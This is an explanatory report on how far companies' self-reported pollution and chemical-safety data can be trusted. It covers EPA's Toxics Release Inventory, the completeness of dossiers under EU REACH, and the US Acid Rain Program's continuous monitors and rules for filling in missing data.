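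ProPublica's reporters acknowledged that companies that had overstated their pollution were much more likely to correct it than companies that had understated it. A company that overstated its releases can improve its reputation by correcting them, while one that understated them would have to admit publicly that it pollutes more than it had reported. After the analysis came out, three more facilities told ProPublica that they were revising their figures, all downward. Asking every plant to check its numbers would therefore probably lower the national total, even if the original errors were evenly split between overstatements and understatements.

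There is less evidence about understatement, but it is troubling. In 2004, environmental groups projected that national releases of certain carcinogens were four to five times as high as companies had reported. ProPublica wrote that there were no studies of the inventory's overall reliability. EPA's *TRI Data Quality Reports* describes site visits the agency made in the 1990s to check how plants had applied the thresholds and calculated their releases. But participation was voluntary and confidential, and a plant with careless records had little reason to volunteer.

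### Comparing the reports with the air

Researchers who can't visit plants have looked for other ways to test the reports. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared measurements of 12 chemicals from more than 5,000 EPA air monitoring stations with the releases that plants within 50 kilometers of the stations had reported. According to Long, Stretesky and colleagues (2023), in *Validity and Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton wanted to know whether air emissions had really fallen by 48 percent during the 1990s, as companies' reports implied.

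The large reported drops did not always coincide with similar drops at the monitors. This is evidence against the reports' accuracy, but not conclusive evidence, because a monitor picks up whatever is in the air, including exhaust from cars and smoke from plants too small to report. Concentrations could stay high even if the reporting plants did cut their emissions. Wind and distance also weaken the link between a plant's emissions and a monitor's readings.

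For this reason, de Marchi and Hamilton added a test that uses the digits of the figures themselves. In many large collections of numbers, far more begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers whose first digit is d:

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

The expected share of figures that start with 1 is log10(2), or 30.1 percent, and the share that start with 9 is log10(10/9), or 4.6 percent. If a plant's releases grow steadily from 100 pounds a year, they must double before the first digit becomes a 2. At 900 pounds, they need to grow by only 11 percent to reach 1,000, where the first digit is a 1 again. Figures that range from a few pounds to millions therefore tend to contain many leading 1s. People who make up numbers tend to use the digits too evenly.

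De Marchi and Hamilton expected low first digits to be more common than high ones in the plants' reports wherever this was true of the monitor readings. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not show this pattern, so the researchers concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. First digits can't be used to tell whether the plants lied, rounded heavily or relied on crude estimates, or which plants were responsible.

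In 2001, EPA lowered the reporting thresholds for lead. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used Benford's law to compare reports from before and after the change, and found that accuracy had improved significantly. This surprised them, because the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently fallen. They attributed the improvement to firms' investment in staff and procedures to meet the new rule, and to greater public awareness of the dangers of lead.

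If they are right, a registry can get better data without heavier punishment by making firms set up a proper way to produce them. But a lower threshold also brings in smaller plants, and data that cover a wider range of sizes tend to fit Benford's law better even if nobody has become more careful.

Osiecki, Hussaini and colleagues (2024), in *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law*, were more reassuring about the inventory as a whole. They took total releases from 7,684 sites in areas with declared flood disasters and tested the first digit, the second digit and the first two digits together against Benford's Law. First-digit shares differed from the expected shares by about a third of a percentage point on average, which counts as close agreement. (The paper prints the cutoff as 0.0006, which its result of 0.00345 would fail, but the usual cutoff is 0.006.)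 They saw no sign of widespread errors or manipulation, but cautioned that they had not confirmed any individual figure.

This does not contradict the finding on lead and nitric acid, because Osiecki and colleagues added up all of a site's chemicals, while de Marchi and Hamilton looked at one chemical at a time. Inaccurate figures for lead can easily go unnoticed in a total that consists mostly of other substances.

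Benford's law also can't detect an error that affects every figure in proportion. Suppose the true figures follow the law and every plant reports half of its releases. A halved figure begins with 1 if the true one began with 2 or 3, as when 2,600 becomes 1,300 or 3,800 becomes 1,900. The share of such figures is

P(2) + P(3) = log10(3/2) + log10(4/3) = log10(2) = 30.1 percent

That is also the share of leading 1s in truthful figures. A halved figure begins with 9 if the true one began with 18 or 19, and the share of those is log10(20/18), or 4.6 percent, which is the share of leading 9s in truthful figures. The same is true of the other digits and of any other multiplier, which is why the law holds for kilograms as well as for pounds.

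An outdated emission factor has this effect. If a whole industry uses a factor that is half the true average, every plant's estimate is half what it would have been with the right factor, but the digits still follow Benford's law. The test is therefore better at detecting invented numbers than errors that come from a shared method.

### One entry for two kinds of chromium

Boeing's error would have caused less alarm if the form had distinguished between kinds of chromium. Hexavalent chromium causes cancer and trivalent chromium is not known to, but EPA has plants report chromium compounds as a single category. A few facilities told ProPublica that they released no hexavalent chromium and had no way to record this on the form.

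To estimate health risks, EPA has to guess how much of each plant's chromium total is hexavalent, the most dangerous form. Boeing's reported total was too high, so EPA's estimate of its hexavalent chromium was too high as well. If a plant released only the trivalent form, EPA would estimate a cancer risk from hexavalent chromium even if the plant's report was accurate. A plant whose chromium is mostly hexavalent could look safer than it is.

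EPA staff have known about the problem for years. One called it "a constant topic of conversation" and said the difficulty was getting every facility to provide the extra estimates. Splitting the category would mean more work for plants, some of which may not have the information needed. The present form avoids that work, but it also leaves out information that many plants do have.

### Changing the record later

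A company can revise its reports at any time, including those from years ago. EPA encourages this when better information becomes available, and it regularly updates the figures for past years to reflect revisions and withdrawals. Researchers who download the same year's data at different times may therefore get different totals.

The right to revise is sensible in principle, because it lets companies correct errors such as Boeing's mistaken chromium figures. But companies also choose when to recheck their numbers. ProPublica cites reporting by Sharon Lerner of The Intercept on ethylene oxide, which EPA had found to be 30 times as potent a carcinogen as it previously thought. Several facilities then edited their old reports, which removed a large part of the recorded problem. Some of the new figures may have been more accurate, but the companies had not revised the old figures until those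 figures became embarrassing.

EPA's written policy is stricter than its practice might suggest. Under its *Enforcement Response Policy for Section 313* (1992, since amended), EPA generally takes no action against a company that voluntarily revises a report to reflect new information or better methods. The company should keep records showing that these weren't available when it first filed. But a revision that calls the original work into question can lead to enforcement. The policy also treats a late first report on a chemical as a failure to file, so a company can't present it as a correction.

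Plants have to keep the documents behind a report for only three years. When ProPublica asked in 2021 about reports going back to 2014, companies could legally have discarded the evidence for the older ones. This short retention period fits poorly with the right to revise a report at any time.

### Almost nobody claims a trade secret

Trade secrecy claims are common in TSCA filings but hardly affect the release inventory. Plants filed six for 2018, six for 2019 and 13 for 2020, according to EPA's *Trade Secret Claims for Community Right-to-Know and Emergency Planning (Renewal)*.

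The law explains part of the difference. A plant can withhold only a chemical's identity, not the amount it releases. It must substantiate the claim when it files the report, by answering six questions and certifying the answers, and it must renew the claim every year. Members of the public can petition EPA to review a claim. Most chemicals in the release inventory are also old and familiar, so plants have less to hide than a company filing a TSCA notice for a new molecule.

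Having to justify a claim in advance and repeat it every year seems to deter companies, even when nobody checks. Strict review has been too rare to be the explanation. The public has filed two petitions in the program's history, in 1989 and 1990, and EPA carried out no complex reviews in the three years before it wrote its account.

Companies may be making more secrecy claims across right-to-know reports as a whole, which cover stored chemicals as well as releases. According to a 2026 summary by PolicyRisk, EPA raised its estimate of the yearly paperwork for these claims from about 2,700 hours to 7,021 because companies submitted more of them for 2023 and 2024. If EPA still allows 9.5 hours per claim, that implies roughly 740 claims a year instead of 283. Most are probably not about releases, since 824 of the 849 claims from 2018 to 2020 were in reports on stored chemicals.

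### Penalties for silence and for error

EPA calculates penalties separately for each chemical, plant and year. The amounts below come from the 2017 update of its enforcement policy. They apply to a company with at least $10 million in sales and 50 employees, at a plant that handles at least ten times the threshold.

| Violation | Penalty before adjustments |
|---|---|
| Report at least a year late, or never filed | $40,779 |
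| Error that seriously reduces the usefulness of the data | $32,623 |
| Other data error that EPA discovers | $24,467 |
| Report less than a year late | $16,312, plus an amount that grows daily |
| Error that the company discloses after November 30 of the year the report was due | $8,156 |
| Error that the company discloses by that date | $3,262 |

Formally, an inaccurate report is a serious violation, and ignorance is not a defense. A company that discloses an error early pays about an eighth of the penalty it would face if EPA found the error. A company that knowingly files false information, or knowingly fails to file, can also face criminal prosecution.

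In practice EPA mostly penalizes companies that didn't file. A missing report is easy to prove. To prove that an estimate is wrong, EPA would need a better figure, and often nobody has measured the release. Former regulators told ProPublica that the effort would hardly be worthwhile, and Long and colleagues describe few cases against companies for inaccurate TRI reports.

In settlements that EPA announced in 2025, US Polychemical agreed to pay $39,800 for failing to report two groups of chemicals over three years, and L.D. McCauley agreed to pay $45,400 for leaving out nitrate compounds for two years. Quality Electroplating's was the only one of these three cases to involve inaccurate data, on nitric acid and cyanide compounds, and it also involved late reports on zinc. It ended in the smallest penalty, $22,900.

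Cases about accuracy took a long time to appear. In April 2001, nearly 13 years after the first reports were due, a California drug and pesticide maker called Catalytica Bay View settled for $71,673 over inaccurate and incomplete forms, missing records and one late report. EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results* describes the case as one of the regional office's first actions against a company for data quality errors.

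This pattern of enforcement gives companies a good reason to file a report but a weaker reason to make it accurate. EPA does try to find plants that fail to file. Because TRI reports are annual, unlike those for the TSCA inventory, it can see which plants reported the previous year and then stopped, and it contacts them. It sometimes also contacts plants that report to another environmental program but not to the TRI. Plants that have never reported to any program are still hard to find.

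### Did publicity reduce pollution?

Companies reported 54 percent lower releases in 2023 than in 1998, while the US economy grew by 74 percent, according to EPA figures in Oklahoma Farm Report's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025). To credit disclosure with reducing pollution, its supporters would have to show that releases actually fell this much and that companies would not have made the cuts anyway.

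De Marchi and Hamilton's monitor readings give reason to doubt the size of the reported fall, at least for the 1990s. Publicity could have widened the gap between reported and actual releases. A manager whose plant ranks high on a list of polluters has good reason to recheck the calculation, and may find an acceptable method that gives a lower number, while a manager whose plant ranks low will leave the calculation alone. Over the years, this would push the reported total down even if every manager were honest. Most of the corrections that ProPublica prompted lowered the reported numbers.

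Even the real part of the decline has other possible causes. Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and EPA then limited many of the pollutants that plants report. Some factories closed or moved abroad. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, an article on EPA's air toxics rules, discusses how difficult it is to establish what would have happened without a particular regulation. The effect of publicity is even harder to establish, because the first reports exposed all the covered plants at once and left no similar unexposed plants for comparison. Later expansions, such as the addition of seven industries in 1998, don't help much because the inventory has no figures for those plants from before they had to report.

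The best argument for publishing emissions data comes from the stock market. Hamilton showed that investors reacted to the first Toxics Release Inventory figures, and Long and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Konar and Cohen as evidence that companies' reported emissions fall when their share prices do. Managers may be cutting pollution to win investors back, but a company in trouble may also pollute less because it is producing less, and the study relied on the companies' own reports.

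Publicity probably had some effect on pollution. Some managers probably saw their plant's yearly waste added up for the first time when they had to file, and a large total may have led them to ask about wasted materials as well as health. The monitors also matched some of the reported drops. But nobody can work out from the inventory alone how much of the decline publicity caused, because it gives plants a reason to report lower emissions whether or not they have cut them. Distinguishing real cuts from underreporting requires measurements that don't depend on a company's estimates, such as those from continuous monitors in power plant chimneys.

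## European chemicals registration: a condition of sale, and incomplete files

Under REACH, a firm must register a chemical before selling it, and its file must contain both quantities and evidence of the chemical's hazards. A firm therefore has more at stake than under the Toxics Release Inventory, where a plant that reports a wrong figure can keep operating.

### How a firm registers a substance

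The one-tonne threshold applies to each firm separately. If two companies each import 900 kilograms of a solvent, neither has to register, although together they bring in nearly two tonnes.

A firm above the threshold first sends an inquiry to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which puts it in touch with others that have registered the same substance or plan to. The agency received 5,131 inquiries in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The law firm Linklaters' *Simplification of EU Chemicals Regulation* explains that if a registration already exists, the newcomer joins it. One company, the lead registrant, submits the test data for the whole group. The others file their own names, tonnages and uses, and pay a share of the cost. Companies must share data from tests on vertebrate animals.

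The amount of data a firm must submit depends on how much of the substance it makes or imports, and each higher tonnage band adds to the requirements of the bands below it.

| Tonnes a year | Main additions to the file |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical and chemical properties, and basic tests such as skin irritation, mutations in bacteria and harm to water fleas (many older substances need only the properties) |
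| 10 to 100 | Short-term animal studies, harm to fish, and a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day animal study, effects on unborn animals, long-term harm to water life, and build-up in fish |
| 1,000 or more | Further studies of reproduction, and long-term effects on soil and sediment life |

For the expensive studies in the last two rows, a firm without existing data submits a testing proposal and waits for ECHA's approval, a step meant to prevent needless animal tests. ECHA rarely refuses. Of its 129 decisions in 2014, it accepted the proposed tests in 112, changed at least one test in 16 and rejected one proposal, according to CHEManager's *ECHA publishes REACh Evaluation Report 2014*. A file can therefore be legal while containing a plan for a study instead of its results.

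The EU phased in the duty for substances already in use. Firms had to register those above 1,000 tonnes by the end of November 2010, those above 100 tonnes by the end of May 2013, and the rest by the end of May 2018. (Some of the most hazardous had to meet the first deadline at lower tonnages.)

### The two checks

When a file arrives, ECHA has three weeks to check that it is complete. It confirms that the firm has paid the fee and that each required part of the file contains something. REACH expressly excludes the quality and adequacy of the data from this check. A firm may start selling once it passes and gets a registration number, or if it hears nothing within the three weeks.

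ECHA checks compliance later, if at all. Its scientists choose a file and compare it with the legal requirements. If something is missing, they send the registrant a draft decision and invite comments. National authorities can propose changes, which a committee of their representatives must settle unanimously. The final decision sets a deadline, often a year or more away because animal studies take that long. ECHA then examines what the registrant has sent, and if the gap remains, it notifies the national authority that enforces the law.

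The product stays on the market throughout. The rule "no data, no market" therefore applies strictly at the first check, which doesn't assess the data, and only loosely when the second check assesses them.

### What the German agencies found

Germany's environment ministry wanted to know how good the data were, so its agencies began by checking 1,932 files that firms had submitted in 2010 for high-volume substances. *Quality observations on dossiers* (Eisenträger, 2015) describes how three specialists at BfR, the federal institute for risk assessment, examined seven requirements in each file. They finished in five months, at roughly 18 files per working day.

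The screeners worked that fast because they followed a decision tree for each requirement. For build-up in fish, they first separated out inorganic substances, which the standard tests handle poorly, and then looked for an experiment. A study passed if it followed the current international guideline and the firm had tested the substance it was registering. Studies under some outdated guidelines failed, and studies under others were classed as "complex", meaning the screeners couldn't decide.

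If the firm had run no experiment, they looked for its reason. A file without one failed. A file passed if the firm stated that the substance had a log K_ow of 3 or less, where

K_ow = concentration in octanol / concentration in water

Octanol is an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat. A value of 3 means the substance is 1,000 times as concentrated in octanol as in water once it has settled between the two. Substances below that value are unlikely to accumulate much in fish. But the screeners did not check whether the stated value was correct or whether the measure suited the substance, so a file they rated "compliant" could still be wrong on either point.

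Eisenträger lists the usual faults. Firms had used test materials inconsistently, relied on unacceptable studies, or skipped a required test without proper justification.

The agencies then extended the work to substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes and examined the justifications more closely. BfR (2018) gave interim results for more than 3,800 files. The last part of the project, *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020), reported final figures for the lower tonnage band. The researchers screened 2,053 files for standard studies and selected 500 for closer examination. The table gives average shares across the requirements they assessed.

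| Tonnes a year | Compliant | Non-compliant | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more (BfR) | 31% | 32% | 37% |
| 100 to 1,000, interim (BfR) | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| 100 to 1,000, final (Oertel and colleagues) | 45% | 24% | 31% |

True non-compliance in the top tonnage band could be anywhere from 32 to 69 percent, depending on how many of the undecided entries are compliant. In the lower band, the undecided share fell by six percentage points between the interim and final figures, while non-compliance rose by five points and compliance by one. The comparison is crude, but it gives little reason to hope that most of the remaining undecided entries are compliant.

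Non-compliance also varied widely around these averages. In the final report, it ranged from 9 percent for the requirement met most often to 46 percent for the one met least often.

Many of the doubtful entries had no standard test behind them. According to BfR, registrants used one of REACH's legal alternatives for about 70 percent of the requirements on average. They might argue that a test was unnecessary, or use "read-across", which applies the results from a similar chemical. The law encourages this because it spares animals. But registrants who use read-across must show that the two chemicals behave alike, and BfR found that their arguments were often insufficient. Read-across is also much cheaper than a new study, so firms can use it to save money as well as to spare animals.

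### Why ECHA's figures look worse

ECHA's own checks found faults far more often. By the end of 2013 it had checked 1,130 files from the first registration deadline and found faults in 69 percent of them. In 2014, 172 of 283 checks led to requests for more data, and in 2018, 211 of 286 did. Of these years, 2016 was the worst, with 168 requests from 183 new checks, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017).

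These rates describe only the files ECHA checked, and the agency was looking for faulty ones. CHEManager noted that in 2014 ECHA had selected files with clear indications of non-compliance. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 files are faulty, and that computer screening flags 80 percent of the faulty files and 20 percent of the sound ones. The agency would then open 320 faulty files and 120 sound ones, and would report that 73 percent were faulty, although the true rate across all files was 40 percent. Better screening would push the reported rate up even if firms' files were improving, so the jump from 2014 to 2016 is weak evidence of whether the files got worse.

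The German agencies looked at files much more broadly, which helps explain their lower rates. But they also counted something else. Their averages refer to single requirements, while ECHA's figures refer to whole files, and a file needs only one gap to count. If each of n requirements fails independently with probability p, the share of files with at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Oertel and colleagues found an average failure rate of 24 percent across their eight main requirements. If failures were independent, the share of entries failing at least one requirement would be 1 − 0.76^8, or about 89 percent. The real share was probably lower, because a firm that is careless about one requirement tends to be careless about the others. It can't have been much lower than 46 percent, though, because that many entries failed the requirement with the most failures.

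The two sets of figures are compatible. A large minority of individual entries fell short, and quite possibly most files had at least one such entry. Britain, which has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU, gets similar results on a very small scale. Its regulator, HSE, finished 13 checks on newer substances in 2025, and six led to draft decisions, according to *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*.

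A chemical with an incomplete file is not necessarily dangerous. A missing fish study, for example, might show no harm if someone did it. But REACH was supposed to end the need for authorities to find out for themselves whether a chemical was dangerous.

### Stricter checks since 2016

In the first years, software alone did most of the completeness check, and it could confirm that a field contained text but could not evaluate it. Since June 2016, ECHA's staff have also read certain parts, such as a firm's reasons for leaving out a test. In 2025 they did so for 31 percent of the 13,978 new and updated files the agency received. The agency asked for 639 corrections after completeness checks. It issued 13,600 positive decisions and 151 refusals, some for unpaid fees. It therefore refused about one file in 90, which is very different from the rates of problems that scientists find when they read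 the contents.

REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5 percent of the files in each tonnage band for compliance. In 2020 the Commission raised the minimum to 20 percent, to be met by the end of 2023 for substances above 100 tonnes and by the end of 2027 for the rest. The consultancy CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* reports that by the end of 2025 the agency's checks had covered 16,100 registrations, or 23.5 percent of the total.

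The percentage is easier to reach than it sounds. Because many firms share one set of test data, ECHA's 190 full checks in 2025 covered more than 1,170 registrations, about six for each check. It had planned 200, and blamed changes in its teams and computer problems for the shortfall. In 2024 it had managed 313 checks, according to National Law Review. Counting this way is fair enough, since a new study improves the file for everyone who shares it. But an agency that worried only about its quota would choose chemicals with many registrants and leave the obscure ones alone. (The number of substances covered is no help in judging progress. ECHA's release for 2024 gave 3,200 and the one for 2025 gave 2,380, evidently on different bases.)

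The checks do produce data. Between 2021 and 2025, ECHA issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 pieces of information, about 5.6 per decision, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*. The same summary mentions substantial non-compliance in many files and a backlog in following up on earlier decisions. In 2025 ECHA also asked for audits of 12 laboratory studies, 11 chosen at random and one because of a specific concern. Such audits are one of the few ways to detect a flawed experiment when the firm's paperwork is in order.

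Outdated files are another weakness, as they were in the US inventory. REACH always required registrants to update their files "without undue delay", but many didn't. According to a 2019 enforcement finding quoted by the Food Packaging Forum, a research foundation, 55 percent of companies had no system for updates and 18 percent had broken the duty to update. In 2020 the Commission replaced the vague wording with deadlines, typically three months after a change, and longer where the firm has to produce new data.

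Deadlines have not solved the problem. In June 2026, ECHA's statement on its five-year report still listed a lack of timely updates among the main obstacles to its work, according to the copy reproduced by Certifico (2026), an Italian compliance site. Part of the reason may be that firms share a joint file. The Food Packaging Forum describes firms that helped pay for the original registration and then stopped contributing. Once they have their registration number, better data cost them money and might reveal problems with the product.

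The strongest sanction would be to withdraw a company's registration number. ECHA issued 206 decisions to invalidate or revoke registrations in 2025, but many such cases concern companies that have closed down or stopped production. REACH gives the agency no clear power to cancel a registration for inadequate safety data.

### What counts as the same substance

Joint registration depends on firms agreeing that they make the same substance. Under ECHA's guidance, a substance normally takes the name of its main component if that component makes up at least 80 percent of it. Two products with purities of 82 and 99 percent can therefore share a file. They may not be equally safe, since a small impurity can be the most toxic part. The registrants decide among themselves how broadly to define the substance. A firm may want a broad definition to spread the cost of tests over more firms, or a narrow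 one to exclude a competitor or a less pure version of the product.

A firm can also stay within the group and submit some of its own data. REACH allows this if sharing would cost too much or reveal trade secrets, or if the firm disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of studies. The last reason protects firms against a lead that picks convenient results, but it also lets a firm avoid paying for inconvenient ones. CIRS Group reports that ECHA checked 13 of these separate submissions in 2025 and found almost all of them non-compliant. That is a poor result, even though the number is small and the agency probably didn't choose them at random.

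Europe had the same argument as the United States over very small particles, but with a different outcome. ECHA asked registrants of titanium dioxide to describe its crystal forms, nanoscale forms and surface treatments. Firms appealed, and in 2017 the agency's Board of Appeal annulled the request because the law did not then require those details to identify a substance. The Commission then rewrote the law's annexes, and since 2020 registrants have had to describe each nanoscale form, or each group of similar forms, and provide safety information on them in the same registration.

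This is a better design than EPA's single entry and separate one-time report, and it would suit an AI model that exists in several versions. But firms have largely failed to fill in the new parts. According to CIRS Group's summary of the five-year report, toxicity data on nanoforms are severely lacking and most registrants have not met their obligations.

Polymers, which include all plastics, are long molecules built from repeated smaller units called monomers. REACH exempts them from registration, partly because large molecules don't easily enter living cells and partly because there are so many polymers. Instead, a manufacturer or importer must register any monomer that makes up at least 2 percent of the polymer's weight and reaches a tonne a year, unless someone up the supply chain already has. Companies challenged this rule for imported polymers, in which the monomers have already reacted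 and no longer exist as separate chemicals. The EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2009. Without the rule, European plastics makers would have had to pay for data on their raw materials, but their foreign competitors would not.

The compromise still leaves polymers almost undocumented. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, wanted firms to supply hazard data on them. Its *Too little, too late* cited the huge volumes produced and people's exposure through microplastics. Supporters of the exemption can answer that testing every variant would be very expensive and mostly confirm that the material is inert. Requiring data only on the polymers most likely to cause harm would meet much of that objection, but someone would first have to identify those polymers using very little data.

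An intermediate is a chemical that a factory makes only to turn it into another chemical. If the firm keeps it under strictly controlled conditions, so that workers and the environment have almost no contact with it, the firm can submit a file with much less information. This is reasonable because exposure matters as much as toxicity, but it makes the amount of evidence required depend on the firm's own account of how it uses and contains the chemical. Disputes arise over whether the chemical is really being turned into another one, and whether the containment is as strict as the firm claims. ECHA sees only the file, so it often needs a national inspector to settle questions about containment.

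### What the public can see

REACH sorts information into three groups. ECHA always publishes the classification of a substance, the results of toxicity tests and the guidance on safe use. It also publishes study summaries, trade names, impurities and the broad tonnage band, unless it accepts the registrant's explanation of why publication would harm the registrant. By default, ECHA keeps a few other details secret, including exact tonnages, the full composition of mixtures and the names of a firm's customers. It can disclose even these when urgent action is essential to protect health or the environment.

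Secrecy claims appear to be a small part of the system. In 2025, ECHA received nearly 14,000 files and issued 100 decisions on confidentiality requests. Secrecy claims were routine under TSCA, and much of the difference comes from Europe's default of disclosure. A European firm has to justify secrecy item by item and pay a fee, and it cannot claim secrecy for some items. Still, the public mostly gets summaries that the registrant wrote. The full laboratory reports usually stay with the firms, so an outside toxicologist can see the conclusion but cannot reanalyze the data.

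Europe has a second rule that can override trade secrecy. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public access to environmental information, lets authorities protect commercial secrets but requires them to disclose information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. EU law applies this to the EU's own institutions, which must presume that the public interest in disclosure outweighs a company's commercial interests when a document concerns emissions into the environment.

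What must be disclosed then depends on what counts as an emission. Companies argued that the word covered only smoke and waste water from industrial plants. In November 2016 the Court of Justice rejected that reading in two cases about pesticides, one of which began when a Dutch bee protection foundation asked for studies on the insecticide imidacloprid. The court held that emissions include spraying a pesticide on a field and other releases that are foreseeable in normal use. It also held that the public must be able to check whether an authority has assessed those emissions correctly, which gives the public access to studies of residues and long-term effects.

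But the court set a limit in the other case, on the weedkiller glyphosate. A lower court had ordered disclosure because the documents had a sufficiently direct link to emissions. The Court of Justice found that test too loose, since almost any fact about a chemical has some link to its eventual release, and sent the case back. In 2018 the lower court decided that the disputed details of glyphosate's manufacture and impurities could stay secret. A year later it ruled in favor of disclosing studies of whether glyphosate causes cancer, which the EU's food safety authority had refused to release in full.

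An earlier case tested the rule on REACH files. Two campaign groups asked ECHA for the exact tonnages of a long list of hazardous substances, arguing that whatever firms sell will end up in the environment. In 2015 the court disagreed, because putting a substance on the market is not the same as releasing it. The distinction is sensible in law, but the public gets only the broad tonnage band even for a solvent that firms use mainly in open containers, where the exact tonnage would be a fairly good guide to how much evaporates.

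The newest change is *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* (2025), which creates a common platform for EU chemical data, run by ECHA. The data sit in several agencies, in different formats and under different conditions of use, which makes it more likely that two agencies will assess the same chemical differently. Authorities will have full access to the platform, including to confidential material. Everyone else will see what the original laws already make public, and can file a formal request for the rest.

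The platform does not reopen old confidentiality claims. Authorities that use a file must respect its original confidentiality markings, and data that nobody has assessed for confidentiality are not made public. Some sensitive material is excluded from the platform, such as the exact composition of hazardous mixtures that firms report for poison centers. The platform will, however, contain a database of study notifications, in which firms must record studies for regulatory purposes when they commission them. Officials will at least be able to ask a firm why the result of a test it ordered never appeared in a file.

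### Unregistered imports and an abandoned reform

National authorities punish violations of REACH, and the regulation requires only that penalties be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The penalty for selling an unregistered chemical therefore depends on the country where an inspector finds it. Customers also put some pressure on suppliers to register, because suppliers of hazardous chemicals must print the registration number on the safety data sheet, and customers can easily notice when it is missing.

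Imports are harder to police. Importers and the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers now account for 81 percent of registrants, according to CIRS Group's summary, so much of the evidence concerns factories outside the EU. In a recent enforcement project, inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks. One in three substances in the imported mixtures they examined lacked the required registration, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for environment ministers. The inspectors had chosen their targets, according to the EU information platform Transition Pathways, so the rate for all imports is probably lower. According to the same account, when inspectors found a faulty product before customs had released it, they almost always kept it out or made the importer correct the problem first.

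Officials can thus enforce a condition of sale at a border by stopping the goods. The condition is harder to enforce for parcels that consumers order online, which the Council note identifies as a growing difficulty.

The Commission had promised in 2020 to revise REACH and deal with the bad files and the unregistered imports. In spring 2025 it presented its ideas to national authorities. According to Bloominglobal's *Detailed Explanation of the EU REACH 2.0 Revision* (2025), registrations would last ten years, and ECHA could revoke any that had expired or that the firm had failed to update. The United States had put the same ten-year limit on secrecy claims, whereas the Commission's limit would have applied to the right to sell. The EEB, an environmental group, acknowledged in *CEFIC asks included in Commissions proposals shared during CARACAL 54 meeting* (2025) that the Commission still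 meant to tackle non-compliance, but called its measures weak.

On 26 September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's proposals before publication, rejected the draft revision of REACH. Environment commissioner Jessika Roswall told ministers in October that she had no timeline, as Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation* reported. On 27 April 2026 she announced that the Commission would not issue the proposal, because firms needed legal certainty. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) attributed the decision to pressure from member states, notably Germany, whose agencies had produced much of the evidence of bad files.

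The Commission now plans to amend the annexes of REACH through a committee procedure instead of a full new law. It could still use this procedure to demand more data on low-tonnage substances. It appears to be no longer considering registration of polymers or changes to the registration procedure itself, including the ten-year limit. Roswall also promised stronger enforcement but gave no details. The Council note in June included a question for ministers about which measures, legislative or otherwise, might close the compliance gap.

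## Emissions data checked by instruments: acid rain and methane

When officials doubt a figure in a chemical inventory or a pollutant register, they can usually check it only against the company's own paperwork. For two kinds of air pollution in the United States, they can also check it against measurements. Coal power plants have instruments that measure their sulfur dioxide emissions hour by hour, and the results go straight into the official record. Researchers measured methane from oil and gas fields using trucks, planes and satellites, and found that the official figures were far too low.

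### A monitor in every chimney

Sulfur dioxide from coal-burning power plants made rain acidic and damaged forests and lakes in many parts of the United States. Under the Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, EPA capped the plants' total emissions and issued allowances that companies could trade, each permitting one ton of emissions. At the end of the year, a plant needed an allowance for every ton it had emitted. If it fell short, it automatically paid a penalty higher than the price of the missing allowances, and it was allowed to emit less the following year.

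All of this depended on reliable emissions figures, so plants had to install continuous monitors and report electronically every quarter. Software flagged gaps and inconsistencies, and EPA staff in Washington compared plants with one another and with outside data, mostly without visiting them. Under the Clean Air Act, companies can't claim that emissions data is confidential, so the public can see the figures.

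But monitors break down, and a plant with high emissions might benefit when its monitor does. In *Next Generation Compliance*, Giles (2022), who ran EPA's enforcement office from 2009 to 2017, gives much of the credit for the program's success to how it handles missing readings. A plant must fill each gap with a substitute value, which gets less favorable to the plant as the gap lengthens and as the monitor's record gets worse.

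eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the details. The procedures depend on the monitor's availability, meaning the share of operating hours with valid readings. eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* sets out how to calculate that share, normally over the previous 8,760 operating hours, which is a full year of continuous running.

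Suppose a plant emits one ton of sulfur dioxide an hour, at a steady concentration of 400 parts per million (ppm) in its chimney gas. Over the last 720 hours of valid readings, 10% were above 480 ppm, 5% were above 520, and the highest was 700. The maximum potential concentration, which the plant has to calculate in advance, is 2,000 ppm. The monitor then fails for 48 hours, during which the plant actually emits 48 tons. The last column uses an allowance price of $200, roughly that of the early 2000s.

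| Monitor availability | Substitute value | Tons charged | Cost of the extra tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 480 ppm (90th percentile) | 57.6 | $1,920 |
| 90% to 95% | 520 ppm (95th percentile) | 62.4 | $2,880 |
| 80% to 90% | 700 ppm (highest reading) | 84 | $7,200 |
| Below 80% | 2,000 ppm (maximum potential) | 240 | $38,400 |

The plant pays for five times what it emitted if its monitor is badly neglected. Similar rules apply to the instrument that measures gas flow, so the overestimates multiply if both fail.

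If a monitor is available at least 95 percent of the time and a gap in its data lasts no more than 24 hours, the plant fills the gap with the average of the hour before and the hour after. This avoids penalizing plants for ordinary repairs, but it leaves a small loophole. A dishonest operator could switch off the monitor for an afternoon, burn dirtier coal, and report the average of the cleaner hours on either side. The operator could do this for at most 438 hours a year before availability fell below 95 percent, after which the same rule would cover only gaps of up to eight hours.

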